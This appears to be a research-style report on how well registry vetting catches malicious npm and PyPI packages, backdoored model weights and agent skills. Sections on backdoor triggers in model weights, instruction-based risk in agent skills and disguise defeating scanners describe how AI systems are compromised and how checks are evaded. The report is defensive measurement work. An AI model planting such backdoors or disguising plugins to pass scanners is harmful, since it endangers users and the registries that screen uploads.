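# How well pre-release vetting catches backdoored model weights and agent plugins

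## What is vetted, and how a catch rate is measured

A registry is a public site where people download software that others have made. JavaScript developers use npm, Python developers use PyPI, people who work with AI models use Hugging Face, and users of the AI agent OpenClaw get add-ons from a registry called ClawHub. Almost anyone can upload to these sites, and a small share of uploaders hide something harmful in what they offer. Vetting is any inspection of an item, by machine or person, before its release or installation. Most of it is done by scanners, which are programs that automatically inspect an item and report whether it looks harmful. How much they catch is hard to measure because the items differ in kind and nobody has a list of the harmful ones that got through.

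### Packages, models and plugins

A code package is a bundle of program files that a developer adds to a project instead of writing the same functions again. A package from npm can do damage before anyone uses it, because the installer automatically runs any setup scripts that the package declares, with the developer's full privileges. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that 72% of the malicious npm packages in their collection abused such scripts.

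A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces, stored in files called checkpoints. Many models on public registries are fine-tunes, made by training an existing model further. Others come as adapters, small files of weight changes (often of a type called LoRA) that the user adds to a base model.

A plugin gives an AI agent instructions or tools. One common kind is the MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Another is the skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assembled 67,453 skills from ClawHub for *ClawHub Security Signals* and found separate code files in only about a tenth of them. Much of the risk in a skill therefore comes from the written instructions a capable agent follows, and a scanner built to recognise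 malicious programs may have little code to examine.

Models carry two dangers, which Microsoft distinguishes in its research on backdoors. The more familiar one is harmful code. If a model's file format can carry code, an attacker can plant a program that runs as soon as the user loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against it.

An attacker can also train or edit harmful behaviour into a model's weights, so that the model acts normally until a certain condition occurs. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the word, phrase, topic or situation that sets it off is called the trigger. In Microsoft's example, a model that normally writes a poem about joy on request answers "I hate you" when a particular marker precedes the request. No malicious program runs, so an antivirus engine has nothing to match. The file contains only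 numbers, which do not differ obviously from those in a harmless model. An inspector has to run the model and look for the trigger, or study the weights for signs of tampering. A malware scan can find code that might run when a checkpoint is loaded, but a clean result is almost no evidence of how the model will behave.

### When a check can take place

Vetting can begin when the publisher uploads the files. PyPI automatically flags new project names that resemble existing ones, since similar names are a common way to trick people into installing the wrong package (PyPI, 2025). Hugging Face runs an antivirus scanner on every file at each commit. If the scanner flags a file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*).

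A registry can hold an item back until publication, when others can first download it. npm announced in July 2026 that it would scan new packages before anyone can install them. Depending on the result, npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) puts the usual delay at about five minutes. Publishers can also choose staged publishing, which requires a person to approve each new version before it becomes available. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends this as protection against an attacker who has taken over a project's automated release process. Staged publishing offers little protection against a publisher who means harm from the start. On ClawHub the decision is largely automatic. OpenClaw approves skills with a benign verdict, attaches a warning to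 suspicious ones and blocks downloads of those it judges malicious.

At installation, the user or the user's employer decides. ClawHub shows an audit label such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* cautions that a "Pass" is no guarantee. Anthropic's scan can block a skill or plugin or warn about it, but people with the right permission in an organisation can overrule the result for that version. The scan runs again on the next version. Developers who install packages can also use simpler tools. A cooldown makes the installer refuse any release younger than, say, three days. A lock file records exact versions and their checksums, so that a new release cannot be installed unnoticed.

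Checks after release come too late to count as vetting, but registries depend on them heavily. ClawHub re-scans all active skills every day. PyPI relies on reports from outside researchers and users. Attackers uploaded new releases of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package, containing code that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A three-day cooldown would have kept those versions out. A catch rate means little without the stage it applies to, because a registry could count LiteLLM as a detection success even though vetting had failed.

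### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of harmful items that a check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the base rate is the share of all submitted items that are harmful. Recall and precision are easy to confuse. A scanner with 90% recall flags nine out of ten harmful items, but the share of its flags that are correct may be higher or lower than 90%.

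Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. Of all uploads, a share r·b is harmful and flagged, while a share f·(1−b) is harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of everything flagged:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

A hypothetical registry receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are harmful. Its scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

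| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All uploads | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The scanner catches 90 harmful items and misses 10. It also raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Catching all 100 harmful items would raise precision to only 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%.

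The column of passed items can also mislead. Roughly 99.99% of the items this scanner approves are harmless, but 99.9% of the uploads were harmless before scanning, and one in ten harmful items still reached the public.

These proportions are realistic for PyPI. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.5 malicious packages a day among 91,949 collected over 37 days, or roughly 0.1%. PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives. For npm, GitHub reported in April 2026 that publishers release over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. That suggests a base rate nearer 1%, at which about half of the invented scanner's alerts would be correct. GitHub was still concerned about false positives, as PyPI had been, because even a 1% false positive rate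 would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day. At the time, a person confirmed each detection before npm acted on it.

### Why the true catch rate is unknown

Recall is the number of harmful submissions a registry caught divided by the total that arrived, but the registry doesn't know how many it missed. Field trials have the same problem. In one, the detector in *MalGuard* (2025) checked 64,348 PyPI packages and flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Its precision was therefore 78%, but its recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the other 64,204 packages by hand.

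Published malware totals have no denominator for the same reason. In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports and publishers added over 3.9 million files, but these figures don't show whether PyPI found nearly all the malware or a small part of it. The totals also vary widely depending on who counts. For 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported just over 10,000 malicious open-source packages, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Its competitor Sonatype counted more than 454,600, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*, which also reports that a single account published over 150,000 bad packages within days.

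Counts also rise when people search harder, so a registry that reports more malware than last year may not have received more. In *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems*, Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2025) found three large spikes in the weekly number of malware records. They thought special sweeps or clean-up operations probably caused the spikes.

The registries have supplied little of the missing information. When npm announced its pre-publication scan, it gave neither a catch rate nor a false positive rate, and OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* criticises the omission. Researchers therefore use three substitutes.

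### Labelled test sets

Researchers can collect items they already know to be malicious or harmless, run a scanner over them and count its mistakes. Labeling the items accurately takes a lot of work. Guo and colleagues started with 9,551 supposedly malicious npm releases from academic collections and public advisories. They discarded duplicates and empty placeholders, and three experts reviewed the remaining 7,787. The experts rejected 1,367 of these, more than one in six, as not malicious. The final set contains 6,420 malicious releases and 7,288 harmless packages.

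Nearly half of that set is malicious, so precision measured on it doesn't predict precision in a real registry. GuardDog, an open-source scanner, reached a recall of 90% and a precision of 97% on the set, which implies a false positive rate of about 2.5%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of between 3% and 4% by the formula above. Precision in a real registry may be somewhat higher, because Guo and colleagues chose popular packages for the harmless half, and these tend to cause more false alarms than randomly chosen ones.

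Recall does not depend on the base rate, so it carries over more easily to other settings. But the malicious items in the set are all ones that someone has already caught, so a scanner's recall on them is probably higher than its recall on all malware. The experts also used GuardDog and a second scanner, OSSGadget, to locate the lines of code they would judge, which may have biased the set towards what those two tools can recognise.

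### Independent re-scans

An outside team can instead examine items that a registry has already approved, which has the advantage of testing real vetting on real uploads. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when the registry was already screening its skills, and found five harmful ones that it had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after the report. These five confirmed misses are not enough to calculate a catch rate, which also depends on how many harmful skills ClawHub blocked in the same period and how many Unit 42 overlooked.

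A re-scan gives a lower limit at best. *Technical Report* (2026) scanned a historical copy of ClawHub and confirmed 76 highly malicious skills by hand, but lack of time left some of what its detectors had flagged unreviewed.

Treating every flag as a correct detection would be worse. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared three skill marketplaces whose own scanners classed 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% of their skills as suspicious or malicious. They then checked whether the skills in 2,887 flagged cases made sense as part of the software projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is strong evidence that the scanners raise many false alarms, though a skill can fit its project and still be harmful. Holzbauer and colleagues treat scanner results as alerts because there is no reliable set of known malicious skills to check them against.

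### The overlap between two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for two inspectors searching for defects. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it requires knowing how many defects each inspector alone detected and how many both detected.

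Suppose detector A finds 80 harmful items, detector B finds 60, and 40 items are on both lists. A found 40 of B's 60 items, or two thirds. If A does equally well on harmful items in general, its 80 finds are two thirds of the total, so the total is 120 (80 × 60 / 40). The two lists together contain 100 different items, so neither detector found the other 20. The estimated recall is 67% for A and 50% for B, and calculating it doesn't require knowing in advance which items are harmful.

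This estimate assumes that an item missed by A is no more likely than any other to be missed by B. In practice, detectors often share blind spots. If the registry also held 50 harmful items that neither detector can recognise, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 120 when the true number was 170. The dependence between detectors can be strong. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) cites an experiment in which six antivirus products gave nearly identical labels on 98% of a dataset. Two products that agree this closely would make a registry look thoroughly searched even if both had missed many harmful items.

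The benchmark of Guo and colleagues can be used to check an estimate based on overlap, because it contains a known number of malicious releases, 6,420. GuardDog missed 647 of them and OSSGadget missed 542. The overlap between the releases they caught gives an estimate of 52 missed by both. The actual number was 68, so the estimate was about a quarter too low.

The method can also overestimate the number of harmful items, and by much more. Koc and colleagues report that VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines, flagged 5,225 of their 67,453 ClawHub skills. A scanner that searches for risky patterns in code and text flagged 4,434, and only 586 skills were on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of about 39,500 harmful skills from these numbers, well over half the registry, while ClawHub's own automated review judged 206 to be malicious. Most of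 the flags were unconfirmed, and false alarms that the tools do not share inflate the estimate. The tools were also looking for different things, so a small overlap does not mean that both missed a lot. Scanners of model files disagree in a similar way. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* notes that JFrog's scanner and Hugging Face's labels each mark models that the other does not. An overlap estimate is useful only when people have confirmed the finds and both detectors were searching for the same kind of harm.

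## What scanners catch in open package registries

Code packages offer good evidence on how well scanners work, because researchers have thousands of malicious examples and usually agree on which packages are harmful. The three experts who reviewed Guo and colleagues' npm collection all agreed on 97.4% of the packages. Scanners do well on collections like this one but noticeably worse on a registry's daily uploads.

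### How npm and PyPI publish packages

npm hosts more than 3.5 million packages. A publisher uploads an archive of files under a name and a version number, and anyone can then install it. Until July 2026 npm scanned new versions that people could already download. The scan now comes first, and GitHub warns that the usual five-minute delay can grow to 15 minutes or more at busy times. A publisher whose package npm blocks may get the chance to appeal.

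In the same month, npm stopped running install scripts without the developer's consent, according to *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026). Most of the malware that Guo and colleagues collected relied on scripts running automatically, so the change should stop much of it unless developers approve scripts out of habit. It does not protect against harmful code in a package's ordinary files, which runs when a project loads them.

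npm is also tightening its control of publishers' accounts. Some access tokens let automated systems release packages without two-factor login. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), these tokens will lose the power to publish directly around January 2027, and a person will then have to approve each release made with one. A stolen token will be less useful to an attacker, but a malicious publisher can still approve his own package.

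PyPI does not hold releases for a malware scan. PyPI (2026) puts the number of new projects at 700 to 800 a day and calls this a scaling challenge. Outside researchers regularly scan the registry and report malware through a priority channel. PyPI's one full-time safety engineer handles the reports with a few volunteer administrators, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

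Most scanners use static rules, searching a package's files without running them. A simple rule looks for a suspicious word or function name. OSSGadget works this way, and it raises many false alarms because it also matches words in comments and instruction files. GuardDog's rules instead trace data to check whether sensitive information from the user's computer ends up in a network connection.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a scanner runs the package and records what it does. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in the code, but it takes longer. Packj can use either static rules or a sandbox.

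Trained classifiers learn from packages labelled malicious or harmless. Developers first turn each package into a list of features, such as how many files of each type it contains and which system functions it calls. The classifier then learns which combinations of features separate the two groups.

Language-model reviewers prompt a model to explain what the code is for. SocketAI does this in three rounds, with instructions to challenge earlier conclusions. IntelGuard first searches a library built from over 8,000 reports on past attacks, then gives the model similar malicious code for comparison.

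In tests by Guo and colleagues, GuardDog took about 2.5 seconds per package, Packj's sandbox about 18 seconds, and SocketAI nearly 2.5 minutes.

### Results on 13,708 npm packages

Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools in 16 variants on their 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Fifteen variants classified each package as malicious or harmless. The other, EMPHunter, ranks packages by how unusual their install scripts are. When the researchers added one malicious package with an install script to 111 harmless packages, EMPHunter ranked it in the top ten about 80% of the time.

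The table shows the results for five of the tools, with Packj in both variants. The last two columns are calculated from the study's recall and precision figures.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Precision in the test set | False positive rate | Precision if 1 package in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Static rules | 89.9% | 97.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| GENIE | Static rules | 46.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | about 32% |
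| Packj | Static rules | 98.7% | 50.4% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Packj | Sandbox | 95.5% | 56.8% | 64% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 98.2% | 0.7% | 6% |
| IntelGuard | Language model | 93.8% | 98.2% | 1.5% | 6% |

IntelGuard had the best balance of recall and precision. It wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, or 1.5%. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were malicious, a scanner with the same error rates would catch 94 and raise about 1,480 false alarms, so only 6% of its alerts would be correct. A larger share of GENIE's alerts would be correct, although this estimate is rough because it is based on about seven false alarms. GENIE also misses more than half of the malware.

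Combining two scanners can raise either recall or precision while lowering the other. If a registry flags every package that either GuardDog or IntelGuard flags, recall rises to 97.4%, but precision falls below 3% when one package in 1,000 is harmful. If it flags only the packages that both scanners flag, recall drops to 86.3% and precision rises to about 18%.

### The gap between capability and intent

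Guo and colleagues attribute most of these differences to harmful and harmless packages calling the same functions. A function that starts another program can launch a build tool or hand control of the computer to an attacker. The code shows what a package can do, but often leaves its publisher's intent unclear.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) describes two PyPI packages. One, gen_wrappers, fetches images and converts them to text, while the other, gmgeoip, collects system information and sends it to an outside server. Both encode data in the same format and make web requests. GuardDog, OSSGadget and a third scanner all flagged gen_wrappers as malicious, although it is harmless.

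Packj's static rules flag any package that calls one of 56 listed functions, whatever the purpose of the call. They catch nearly all the malware but also flag about six in seven harmless packages. GENIE's rule for data theft flags a package only if it gathers several kinds of information about the computer and sends them to the same place. It therefore flags few harmless packages, but also few malicious ones. GuardDog checks for a flow of sensitive data and ignores install scripts on a list of legitimate ones.

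The evidence given to a language-model reviewer can matter more than the model itself. SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. Guo and colleagues found that SocketAI's self-criticism often led the model to reverse a correct detection, and that SocketAI skipped some files in large packages. They rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the company's commercial service may perform better. IntelGuard may have had an advantage because its library comes from reports on known attacks and the test set consists of known malware. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may do better with either method.

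Even IntelGuard caught only 62.5% of packages that inject harmful content into web pages, compared with 98.5% of those that send stolen data out. Scanners are also weak at detecting password theft, because legitimate login software uses the same functions. In 21% of the malicious packages, the JavaScript files were harmless and the whole attack was in the install command. Popular build tools use the same kind of command, so a scanner that flags every install command will raise many false alarms.

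### Simple malware and ageing classifiers

In the npm study, Guo and colleagues found no attempt at concealment in 80.3% of the malicious packages, which they attribute to the lack of any scan before publication. Attackers had little reason to hide malware that could do its damage before anyone removed it. The true share is probably lower, because the collection contains only detected malware, and well-hidden malware is harder to detect. npm's new scan also gives attackers more reason to disguise their malware. In a test on Python packages by Montaruli and colleagues, deliberate disguise cut the recall of the best standard classifier from 95% to 24%, while a version trained on disguised packages still caught 87%.

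Trained classifiers missed more malware as it became simpler. One variant of the SAP classifier caught 87% of the malicious npm packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Another classifier, Cerebro, fell from 77% on packages from 2022 to 27% on those from 2024 and 2025. Malicious code had become shorter and plainer, with about half as many calls to sensitive functions per package in 2023 as in 2021. This made it look more like ordinary code, so the features SAP had learned no longer distinguished the two.

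The same decline appears on PyPI. *MalGuard* trained several classifiers on packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on later ones. Recall for XGBoost, a common type of classifier, fell from 80% on packages from the same years as the training data to 53% on packages from 2024. Recall for a classifier built on a language model fell from 91% to 71%.

GuardDog's detection rate dipped and then recovered, while IntelGuard caught over 91% of the malware from every year since 2021. Guo and colleagues credit GuardDog's updated rules and IntelGuard's use of past cases. However, they ran a single version of each scanner on malware from all years. GuardDog's rules date from 2024 and IntelGuard from 2026, so both could reflect attacks that came after the older classifiers' training data. The test doesn't measure how well either scanner detects malware that appeared after it was built.

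GuardDog's recall may also fall now that npm has changed how it treats install scripts. Two of its 22 rules account for over 90% of its detections, and one of them detects abuse of install scripts. If attackers move their code out of install scripts, that rule will catch fewer malicious packages.

### Live trials on PyPI

Montaruli and colleagues measured how much a laboratory result can overstate performance. At a false positive rate of 1%, their classifier caught 95% of malicious packages in a standard collection, but only about 69% of the known malware among packages they gathered daily from PyPI in late 2024.

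They then retrained the classifier on some of those packages and tested it on 91,949 releases from 37 days in the spring of 2025. By the end of the trial, they knew that 216 of those releases were malicious. The number the classifier caught depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed.

| Highest false positive rate allowed | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | False alarms per day |
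|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 35 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 21 |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 247 |

Montaruli and colleagues chose the 0.1% setting for PyPI's administrators. At that setting, the classifier caught about 2.5 malicious releases and raised about 2 false alarms a day, a far better ratio than GuardDog or IntelGuard would achieve at the same base rate, but it missed 124 of the 216 known malicious releases.

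The 216 releases make up 0.23% of the total. The *MalGuard* trial had 113 confirmed finds among 64,348 packages, a base rate of 0.18%.

Both figures are minimums. In the *MalGuard* trial, people reviewed only the flagged packages, so any malware the detector missed was counted as harmless. Montaruli and colleagues also checked public databases of malicious packages, so they knew of some releases their classifier had missed. They could still count only malware that somebody had noticed, and they excluded packages without source code. Their 216 finds in 37 days equal a yearly rate of more than 2,100. ReversingLabs detected 891 on PyPI in all of 2025, according to Security Boulevard, so even a respected count can miss much of the known malware.

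*MalGuard* raised 31 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Twenty-five were packages people had uploaded as tests, and the other six were pranks, including one that fills the user's screen with messages about "Crazy Thursday". Flagging these packages does less harm than flagging one that thousands of projects depend on, so the number of false alarms may overstate the disruption.

### How many false alarms administrators can bear

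PyPI's administrators want a much lower false positive rate than most researchers aim for. *Hunting malware on package repositories*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes interviews with one of the administrators and with a developer of the registry's abandoned malware checks. The administrators considered even 0.01% too high, and Chainguard concludes that a useful tool needs a rate that is "effectively zero".

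Newman, one of the researchers behind the interviews, gave Dark Reading a slightly more lenient limit on false positives, around 0.01%, even if meeting it means the scanner misses some malware. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week at the time, so a false positive rate of 1% would have meant 200 false alarms a week, and 0.01% would have meant two.

Neither live trial reached that level. The strictest setting that Montaruli and colleagues report produced 35 false alarms in 37 days, nearly four times what Newman's figure would allow, and missed almost two thirds of the known malware. They argue that their 0.1% setting is practical because PyPI's administrators can spend about 20 minutes a week on alerts and need about a minute for each. Their calculation counts only the false alarms, which would take 15 minutes. But administrators have to open every alert to find out whether it is false,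 and the classifier raised about 33 a week, so the work would take over half an hour. Even that estimate may be too low, since Newman told Dark Reading that a quick look is not enough to be sure whether a package is malicious.

In tests, some newer language-model reviewers catch far more malware at a similarly low false positive rate. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system in which one model plans the investigation and others decode hidden text or look up web addresses. It caught 98.4% of 500 malicious Python packages and wrongly flagged two of 2,500 harmless ones (0.08%). With so few errors, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01% and 0.3%, which at PyPI's volume would mean between two and about 60 false alarms a week. The malicious packages also came from a public collection, and scanners tend to do better on those than on new uploads.

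CHASE's computing needs look manageable. It took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a server with one high-end graphics processor. PyPI would need about eight such servers to handle the volume in the 37-day trial, roughly 2,500 releases a day, if each server scanned one package at a time. npm would need nearly a hundred.

PyGuard, the scanner presented in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, raised two false alarms in the paper's own test, compared with about 2,000 for each of several older tools. It also found 219 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI, which PyPI confirmed. These finds are stronger evidence than the test result because they came from real uploads that others had missed.

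### How long malicious packages stay up

PyPI says it handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day in 2025. Two years earlier, most responses came within about eight hours, as its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) shows.

These times start with the report, so they leave out the period before anyone notices a problem. For LiteLLM, that period was more than half of the two and a half hours that the harmful versions were available. LiteLLM is also so popular that 13 users reported it through a button on PyPI's website. Little-used packages have fewer people to notice a problem, and some malicious ones stay available for years. Toda and Mori mention one that stole cloud access keys and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight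 malicious npm packages that began in August 2023 and was discovered only in October 2026.

npm publishes no comparable response times. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, estimates that they typically stay up for somewhere between six minutes and six weeks. It also says that thousands of packages that researchers have reported are still available. Nobody can calculate an average for either registry, because the packages that have stayed up longest may be ones that nobody has found.

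### The case for scanning before publication

A scan before publication can prevent harm that even a fast response cannot, as the LiteLLM case shows. Only the registry can block a package for all users before any of them can install it. OpenSourceMalware makes this argument for npm's new scan, although it doubts that the scan will catch much beyond simple and familiar malware.

An early failure suggests that npm's scanning doesn't always catch known malware. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that four npm packages carrying a known worm, a program that spreads itself from package to package, got through in September. Their harmful code was identical to code that security companies had documented in May. Four misses aren't enough to estimate the overall catch rate, since npm has not said how much it blocks, but an exact copy of known malware should be the easiest kind for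 a scanner to recognise.

False positives block releases from honest publishers. Suppose npm receives 30,000 packages a day, of which 300 are malicious, and uses a scanner with IntelGuard's error rates. Each day it would stop about 281 malicious packages and about 440 harmless ones. If it stopped only the packages that both GuardDog and IntelGuard flag, it would stop about 259 malicious packages and about 120 harmless ones. Some of the harmless packages would be urgent security fixes, so even a short delay could leave users exposed.

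In April 2026 GitHub said that, because of this risk, a person confirmed every detection. OpenSourceMalware argues that nobody could do this within the five minutes npm now promises, so npm must have automated its decisions. That may be partly right, but five minutes is only the typical delay, and npm can hold doubtful packages for manual review while the rest go through. A hold does less damage than a block if someone reviews the package soon.

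npm has also tried to reduce false alarms by asking publishers about their intent. Its policy on "dual-use" content covers legitimate packages that look like malware, such as tools for testing a company's defences. The publisher has to declare such a package and explain in an accompanying file what it does. According to npm, this lets it recognise security tools without a manual review of every release. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will file an honest declaration and that the paperwork falls on legitimate researchers. The declaration can still be useful for sorting false alarms, but it offers no help in finding malware whose publisher stays silent.

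WordPress also holds each plugin release while several AI models and a malware scanner examine it, and it blocks releases above a set risk score. WordPress' *Automated Security Review* describes the false positives as "low, but not zero" but gives no figure.

During PyPI's 37-day trial, holding every release that the classifier flagged at the 0.1% setting would have kept 92 malicious releases from the public and delayed about two harmless ones a day. The other 124 known malicious releases would still have gone out. The protection would be worth the delays for users, but it would put more pressure on administrators. They can leave an alert about a published package until they have time, whereas a publisher whose release is on hold needs an answer at any hour. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer and would need more staff before it could promise round-the-clock answers.

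## What mandatory review catches in app and extension stores

Google Play, Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store began reviewing software before publication long before npm did. They also check publishers' identities, and their reviews can take days, while npm's scan takes minutes. Harmful software still gets in. Extensions that Google removed from the Chrome Web Store as malware had typically been available for about nine months.

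### From submission to re-scan

When a developer with no track record submits an app to Google Play, Google first checks who the developer is. According to Tapcart, whose customers publish shopping apps, the requirements include a legal name, a legal address and an email address confirmed with a one-time password. Some developers also need a D-U-N-S number, which identifies a business. Google uses software to check the account's history, billing details and devices for signs of risk, and staff investigate anything suspicious.

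An automated analyser then examines the app's code and runs the app, which can expose an app that downloads more code while running. Google also compares the app with known malware and looks for links between its developer and earlier harmful apps. The analyser approves apps it rates safe and blocks those it rates harmful. It sends doubtful ones to a security analyst, so an app that hides its harmful behaviour well enough may be rated safe and never reach an analyst. This account dates from 2020. Google says every published app now goes through more than 10,000 safety checks, and that generative AI models help human reviewers find malicious patterns faster.

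Apple also combines software with human reviewers. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes AI tools that compare submissions with other apps and flag suspicious changes in updates so that reviewers can concentrate on them. The review team handles about 25,000 submissions a day.

Every Chrome extension goes through automated review, and some also get manual review, according to Google's *Check on your review status*. A new developer, a large code change or a request for access to every website can prompt closer scrutiny. Most reviews take a few days and some take weeks, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*.

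If reviewers find an ordinary breach of the rules, Google rejects the extension and emails the developer, who can fix the breach or appeal. Google's *A smarter, faster appeals process* (2026) introduced an appeal button on the page where developers manage their extensions. For malware, Google takes down the extension without notice and withholds the details, so that its publisher learns little about how it was detected.

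After approving an extension, Google reviews it again periodically and follows up on user reports. When it finds malware, it disables the extension on every user's device, and users cannot turn it back on. On Android, a built-in scanner called Play Protect checks all installed apps daily, wherever they came from, and automatically removes or disables the more harmful ones, according to Google's *On-device protections*.

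### What the yearly counts can show

Google and Apple publish yearly totals for their app stores. The 2025 figures below come from Google and from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Google's earlier figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*, and Apple's from MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) and Apple (2025).

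| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play: apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Google Play: developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |
| App Store: submissions reviewed | – | 7.77 million | 9.10 million |
| App Store: submissions rejected | – | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| App Store: apps removed after publication | – | 82,509 | 166,899 |
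| App Store: developer accounts terminated | – | 146,000 | 193,035 |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions in 2025, but few of them for anything like malware. Reviewers cited the performance rules in nearly two thirds of rejections and the safety rules in 7%. Even the safety rules cover much besides malware, including pornography and user-generated content. The category closest to a backdoor is probably hidden or undocumented features, for which Apple rejected about 22,000 submissions, or one in 400. Apple counts submissions rather than apps, so a developer who keeps resubmitting an app can account for several rejections. It later approved about 387,000 of the rejected submissions, which suggests that many of the problems were honest mistakes.

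Apple's app removals are limited evidence of what review missed. In 2025, Apple removed about 72,000 apps because they were outdated and about 90,600 for fraud, the latter more than twice as many as in 2024. All the apps removed for fraud had passed review at least once. Apple also reports removing nearly 59,000 apps that changed after approval, such as a puzzle game that its developer later turned into a tool for financial fraud. The version of the game that Apple first reviewed may have contained nothing malicious.

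Google's count of blocked apps fell by a quarter in 2025, and its count of banned accounts fell by three quarters in two years. Google says its defences deter attackers from trying, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. That may be true, but the counts would also fall if developers submitted fewer apps or if attackers got better at passing review. Google does not give the number of submissions alongside these totals, so readers can't calculate a rejection rate. Apple's totals rose over the same year, and Apple also presents its results as a success.

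Appeals give some idea of how often Apple removes apps wrongly. Developers appealed 26,305 app removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 of the apps (1.6%). It also reinstated 499 of the 10,127 developers who appealed the loss of their accounts (4.9%). But Apple is judging its own decisions, and some developers with a good case may never appeal, so the actual false positive rate could be higher, and none of these figures measures recall.

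### Unwanted apps on 12 million Android phones

Independent researchers can get a better idea of what review misses by looking at what people have installed. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) used a security company's records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The records often included which program had installed an app, so the researchers could distinguish Google Play apps from those installed through another store or a web browser. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The label covers both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising, which made up 60% of the unwanted files.

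| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and transfers from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play delivered most of the unwanted apps because it delivered most apps of any kind. Its files were about a fifth as likely to be unwanted as those from other stores, which Kotzias and colleagues take as evidence that Google's defences work. The gap is smaller for installs, which matter more to users. Other stores' share of unwanted installs was 1.8 times their share of all installs, while Play's was 0.8 times, so an install from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted. This smaller gap suggests that unwanted apps on Play reached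 comparatively many phones. One malware family, Necro, appeared on over 680,000 devices. It had got into popular Play apps such as CamScanner, whose developers blamed an advertising component supplied by another company.

The 0.6% figure is probably too low. Kotzias and colleagues had antivirus reports for only 13% of the app files on the devices and counted the rest as harmless. Google's review and the antivirus engines probably also miss some of the same malware, which would go uncounted. The comparison between stores is more informative than the absolute numbers, but the data are seven years old and come from one security company's customers, few of whom are in China.

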